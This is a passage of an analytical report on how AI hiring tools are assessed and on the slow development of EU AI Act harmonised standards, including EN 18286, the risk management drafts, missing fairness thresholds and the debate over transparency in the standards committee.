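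The effect can be large. On the COMPAS data, *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports that the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.24 under strong privacy protection and 0.07 under much weaker protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy for some under-represented groups fell almost to the level of random guessing.

But privacy and fairness don't always conflict. Suleymanov and colleagues also found that methods for reducing bias don't consistently make it easier to work out whose records a model learned from. *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) concludes that the trade-off depends on the data. Similar interactions can occur between other requirements, such as robustness and explainability, according to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025).

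The vendor therefore needs to measure the trade-off on its own data, and the employer needs to see both results. If privacy improves by 0.2 and fairness worsens by 0.1, their equally weighted average rises, even though applicants from small groups may now get less accurate scores.

### Score, profile or pass marks

Supporters of a single score can point out that somebody will combine the results anyway. A manager who looks at X's and Y's separate scores and prefers X has implicitly weighted those scores, and others can't challenge the weights because they aren't written down. A single score is also practical for ranking twenty products or tracking one over time.

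A profile keeps the separate results that a total discards, so the vendor can see what to fix and employers with different priorities can use the same assessment. However, a vendor can advertise only its best result, and a small employer may not know how to weigh five separate ratings. A trust mark is easier to understand, but the buyer has to accept someone else's priorities.

Pass marks on each criterion prevent compensation and suit legal duties, but they make the verdict sensitive to the level chosen. With a pass mark of 0.5 on every criterion, both X and Y pass. At 0.6 only Y passes, and at 0.65 neither does. Measurement errors also accumulate across tests, so a good system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of passing them all. Pass marks also give a vendor no reason to improve once it has reached them.

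An employer can combine all three. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends using a score only to rank systems that already meet the essential constraints. The employer would first set pass marks to rule out failures it won't accept, then rank the remaining tools using declared weights, and keep the full profile on file so that others can check the decision. With a pass mark of 0.6 for fairness, X would be excluded, however robust it was.

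## Standards for assessment and what they leave open

If two employers choose different pass marks, one can accept a CV tool that the other rejects. A technical standard could settle such choices for everybody, but standards bodies have made much more progress on some parts of an assessment than on others. In July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more. The equivalent European committee had published 18 and was developing 35.

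| What a standard could fix | Example for the CV tool | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What "bias" means | ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, but an amendment on generative AI is unpublished |
| Organisational process | How the vendor approves a new language model | ISO/IEC 42001 and the European EN 18286 |
| Metrics | Whether to compare selection rates or error rates | ISO/IEC documents on treating bias and assessing robustness; a European bias standard is in draft |
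| Test procedure | How many paired CVs to run, and with which names | An ISO/IEC series on testing AI, 42119, was in development in July |
| Thresholds | How large a gap between groups fails the tool | None in EN 18286 or the European draft on risk management |
| Assessor competence | Who is qualified to certify the vendor | ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify management systems |

Standards for terminology and process have advanced furthest, and neither requires anyone to decide how good a system must be. Even the terminology is behind the technology: the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, dates from 2022, and its generative AI amendment is due to be published in March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/oprA1:2025* (2025).

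ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard on assessors, has a similar limit. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify how an organisation manages AI. A body that meets them may be good at checking the vendor's procedures without knowing how to test a ranking for bias. ISO/IEC 42007, on designing assessment schemes for AI systems themselves, was still in development in July.

### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

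Most standards are voluntary documents with no special legal status. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and it can acquire legal effect. The European Commission explained the process in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For the AI Act, it works like this:

1. The Commission asks two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on particular legal requirements.
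2. Experts appointed by national standards bodies write a draft.
3. The national bodies open the draft to public comment, a stage called enquiry, and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. The Commission's reply describes manufacturers who rely on a cited standard as "automatically deemed compliant", which is slightly too strong. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to show that a system doesn't conform.

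The presumption also applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. If the CV vendor followed a cited standard on logging, an authority that doubted its logs would have to show what was wrong with them. But the vendor couldn't use that standard to answer a complaint that its tool ranks women too low.

Even after a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a member state can object that it doesn't fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

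### From the request to the speed-up

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act was law, and replaced it in 2025. It asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

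The committee could have saved work by developing some standards jointly with ISO and IEC. In 2024, it declined to do so for risk management and trustworthiness because of "the specificities of the European context", according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in the committee.

The Commission had its own reason to want European standards. It examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, could satisfy the Act's requirement for a quality management system, and rejected it because of "foundational differences" in the definition of risk and the purposes of the management systems. The vendor can still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which some customers may value, but it doesn't give the vendor a presumption of conformity with the Act.

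In February 2025, nearly two years after the standards were first requested, about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts. The main problems were still basic: how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the working groups for final comments. A standard could also skip the final formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, in which case any comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version.

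According to the law firm CMS, supporters thought these measures balanced urgency with transparency, while critics thought a smaller drafting group and fewer steps weakened the principle of consensus. The critics have a fairly strong point about the choice of drafts. CMS reports that the fast-tracked texts concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which involve more contested judgements than a logging format does. A standard might be published and given legal effect before anyone dealt with an objection, raised during the enquiry, to how it measures bias.

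### The first standard and what it covers

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the process. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

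A quality management system is the set of procedures, responsibilities and records through which an organisation controls its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes EN 18286 as a framework for providers' governance, life-cycle control and documentation. The CV vendor might use the standard to decide who approves a new language model, which test results that person must see first, and how long to keep them. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

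EN 18286 may change a lot for compliance departments, but it sets no threshold for fairness or accuracy. The vendor could follow its approval procedure perfectly, record a selection-rate ratio of 0.4 and still release the tool. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, points out that "quality" here means compliance with the whole Act, so the vendor's procedures should also address the Act's requirements for accuracy and data. But neither the Act nor the standard contains a pass mark for those procedures to apply.

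One criterion in the Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. A standard for Article 17 has to concern the company, because the article does. The standards that would mainly describe the product are still in draft.

### Where the other drafts stand

The draft on risk management is the most important for an assessor, because it sets out how a provider decides that a system is safe enough. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version sent out for comment in May, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and evaluates the remaining risk. The provider then monitors whether its controls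 work.

The draft requires the provider's criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose tests show that the CV tool wrongly rejects 2% of suitable applicants because of a career gap caused by illness. A vendor whose criterion is 3% can accept that risk, while one whose criterion is 1% has to reduce it. Both could have followed the process and documented their reasons. The draft's guidance on setting criteria where fundamental rights are at stake is in a non-binding annex.

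This draft is also among the furthest advanced. Its German comment period ended on 11 November 2026, according to the German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Two more drafts reached public comment in the spring. The logging draft entered enquiry on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a comment period of 15 May to 14 July for the cybersecurity draft. The drafts on datasets and on managing bias were listed as under development in July.

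Standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be further behind. Accuracy now has its own part of a wider "trustworthiness framework", and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the German project for that part only to 4 August 2026. Another DIN entry has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title of a different part, but its abstract is about transparency. Luxembourg also lists that part as the transparency draft, so the title is probably left over from an earlier division of the work.

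The risk management draft has a similar problem. It requires readers to use a single document covering logging, transparency and human oversight, which the committee has since split into three. Such references are easy to correct before publication, but they suggest the committee was still settling how the standards fit together more than a year after the Commission raised the problem.

EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation, which gives a rough idea of how long the other standards will take. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited between May and August 2027, depending on whether the European or the German start date is used. Drafts that skip the formal vote could move faster, and those that attract many objections could take longer.

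### How late standards delayed the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. These duties didn't legally depend on the standards, since a provider can show compliance in other ways. But without standards, the CV vendor would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements meant in practice, and could have misinterpreted them.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether support such as harmonised standards was available (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12*, 2025). The proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package to simplify EU digital law, also set latest dates, after which the duties would apply even if the support wasn't ready. The final amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and turned these into fixed start dates: 2 December 2027 for uses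 such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), lists delayed standards as one reason complying had become more burdensome than expected. It also lists delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements, so the standards committee was not solely responsible for the added burden.

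The delay is reasonable for vendors, who get time to prepare using the standards, if these arrive. But it leaves applicants without the Act's high-risk protections for another 16 months, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Fixed dates are probably better than the Commission's original proposal, under which the duties could have started before the latest dates if the standards were ready. Companies with experts on the committee could then have gained some time by working slowly. With a fixed date, they gain none, and they lose the benefit of the presumption if the standards are late. But the December 2027 date leaves little time for delays. At the pace of EN 18286, any draft that entered enquiry after 18 December 2026 would be cited too late, and the accuracy standard is likely to be among them. Even a standard cited in autumn 2027 would leave vendors only weeks to apply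 it.

### Work outside the EU

ISO and IEC are drafting standards to fill several of these gaps. Drafts listed in July 2026 included ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation, and ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating the accuracy of language-processing systems. Their series on testing AI could eventually help two laboratories test the CV tool in the same way, but it wouldn't be enough to determine whether the tool had passed.

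In the United States, NIST has concentrated on how to test AI systems. In July 2025, it published an outline for a possible standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, as part of a project to write "zero drafts", early texts that standards bodies can develop further. In January 2026, it published draft practices for running automated benchmarks on language models. Like its risk framework, these practices are voluntary.

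China has gone further by setting numerical thresholds. A 2024 technical document on the security of generative AI services, TC260-003, requires a provider to test its model on at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Singapore's AI Verify sets no pass mark and leaves readers to judge the results.

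The Chinese document shows that an official body can set general thresholds, but not that 90% is the right one. It could set them because the authorities had already decided what counts as unacceptable. Their list includes discrimination, but also content contrary to "core socialist values". In a country where people are free to dispute such a list, most of the effort would go into agreeing on it.

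### Why the thresholds are missing

A lack of metrics only partly explains why standards don't set pass marks. Researchers have found few metrics outside fairness and robustness, and a committee can't set a pass mark for accountability without one. But fairness has plenty of metrics, and the forthcoming standards still seem unlikely to set a limit on the gap between groups.

The dependence on use better explains the lack of thresholds. EN 18286 applies to every sector, and so does the accuracy draft, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The same error rate can't sensibly apply to ranking CVs, marking exams and controlling a power grid. This is a good reason not to set one threshold for all high-risk AI, but hiring could still have its own. US regulators have used the four-fifths rule for hiring for decades, despite its faults.

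Thresholds for fairness also involve value choices that measurement can't settle, such as which of the conflicting metrics to use. A committee of technical experts has no special authority to make those choices. It can leave them to the provider, and the bias draft may do this in part. The scope given in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The scope also refers to the context of the AI Act, so a provider presumably couldn't write a specification under which discrimination doesn't count as bias, but what the provider doesn't want is still an odd starting point for protecting applicants.

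Most of the delay to EN 18286 came before the formal stages, while experts were agreeing on a text. It took 29 months from the Commission's first request to the start of the enquiry, and less than 12 from the enquiry to citation. Agreement took so long partly because the law was still changing when the experts started. Slow procedure is often blamed, and a standard does need drafting, comments, votes and a review, but shortening the votes will help less than hoped if the experts still disagree about the content.

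### Who writes the standards

Another explanation, from critics, is that the companies that will have to follow the standards also write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public.

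The Commission replied that the work needs technical and industrial expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

That figure is inconclusive, because "independents" could include consultants with industrial clients, and the number of experts doesn't show who has the time to write drafts and attend every meeting. The Commission has no official statistics of its own, and even its officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who pass on information from a meeting mustn't reveal who said it or whom that person works for, unless the person agrees or the official minutes already include it. An outsider therefore can't confirm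 or refute the complaint.

Groups outside industry have a real role. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a consumer organisation has experts in every working group. But money limits what they can do. The EU gives the consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and each has to cover European standards on every subject, not just AI. The environmental group with the same official status mostly monitors the AI work, which may be one reason environmental impact gets little attention.

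The argument for relying on industry is also much stronger for some subjects than for others. Engineers who run these systems know best what a log can record, but they are no better placed than others to decide how many suitable applicants a tool should be allowed to wrongly reject.

It is unclear who is responsible for that kind of decision. In January 2025, the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible" for the content CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that it had a central role before, during and after drafting, including detailed monitoring, but still maintained that it couldn't interfere in technical content if a standard met the legal requirements. If a standard set a fairness threshold, the committee could call the threshold a technical matter, and the Commission could say it had only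 checked the threshold against the law.

The two sides also disagree about secrecy. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing certain harmonised standards because they formed part of EU law. The Commission argues that drafts aren't part of the law until it cites them, and that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That may be legally right, but it means the public has no right to read a standard until the text is settled. People can comment on the committee's choices at the enquiry stage, but they don't see the alternatives it rejected.

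The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. But she also made a series of suggestions for more openness, and a news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), gave these suggestions more prominence than the finding.

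Neither side won outright. The decision is evidence against the claim that the Commission simply approves whatever industry writes. However, the inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the decision does not show that the committee is balanced.

A fully open committee would face the same disagreements about fairness, so influence and secrecy probably don't explain why thresholds are missing. They matter more for whether people should accept any threshold the committee sets.

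### Process first, or one sector at a time

Defenders of the current approach can argue that process standards are the right place to start. All sectors can use them, and experts can agree on them without first agreeing about fairness. They also produce records that later standards will need. If hundreds of vendors keep comparable test results for their CV tools, a future committee can see which error rates are achievable before it sets a limit.

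This is a good argument if the results are comparable. New York City required every audit to use the same ratio, and auditors still disagreed about which groups to include. A process standard that lets each vendor choose its own metric would produce records that nobody can combine. The next step should therefore be a common test procedure, with rules for choosing groups, handling missing data and reporting uncertainty, even if it has no pass mark.

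An employer that sees a reference to EN 18286 in a sales brochure could easily think that somebody has checked the tool. The standard's listing in the Official Journal makes that mistake more likely because it looks like official approval of the product.

Writing standards sector by sector would make thresholds easier to set. A standard for hiring tools could specify the paired-CV test, the minimum number of pairs and the largest acceptable difference. But perhaps dozens of uses would need their own standards, and a committee that has struggled with ten general subjects may not have enough experts to write them. Starting with a few uses that affect many people, such as hiring and credit, would be more realistic.

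Different bodies could also choose the test and the threshold. Technical experts would define how to measure the gap between groups, and a public authority that answers to voters or a parliament would decide how large a gap to allow. The AI Act already provides one possible route, since it lets the Commission write common specifications if harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to use common specifications for now but would reconsider if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

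A wider reform may change the procedure. In October 2026, the Commission published its proposal for a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists subjects the proposal covers, including new transparency and inclusiveness requirements, better access to standards, common specifications, and a Chief Standardisation Officer. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal.

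The new transparency rules could address some of the Ombudsman's concerns, but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. They are unlikely to do so in time to affect how the committee writes most of the first AI standards. Until a standard or an authority sets a limit for hiring tools, the vendor chooses its own acceptable level of risk, and the employer has to ask what that level is and decide whether to accept it.
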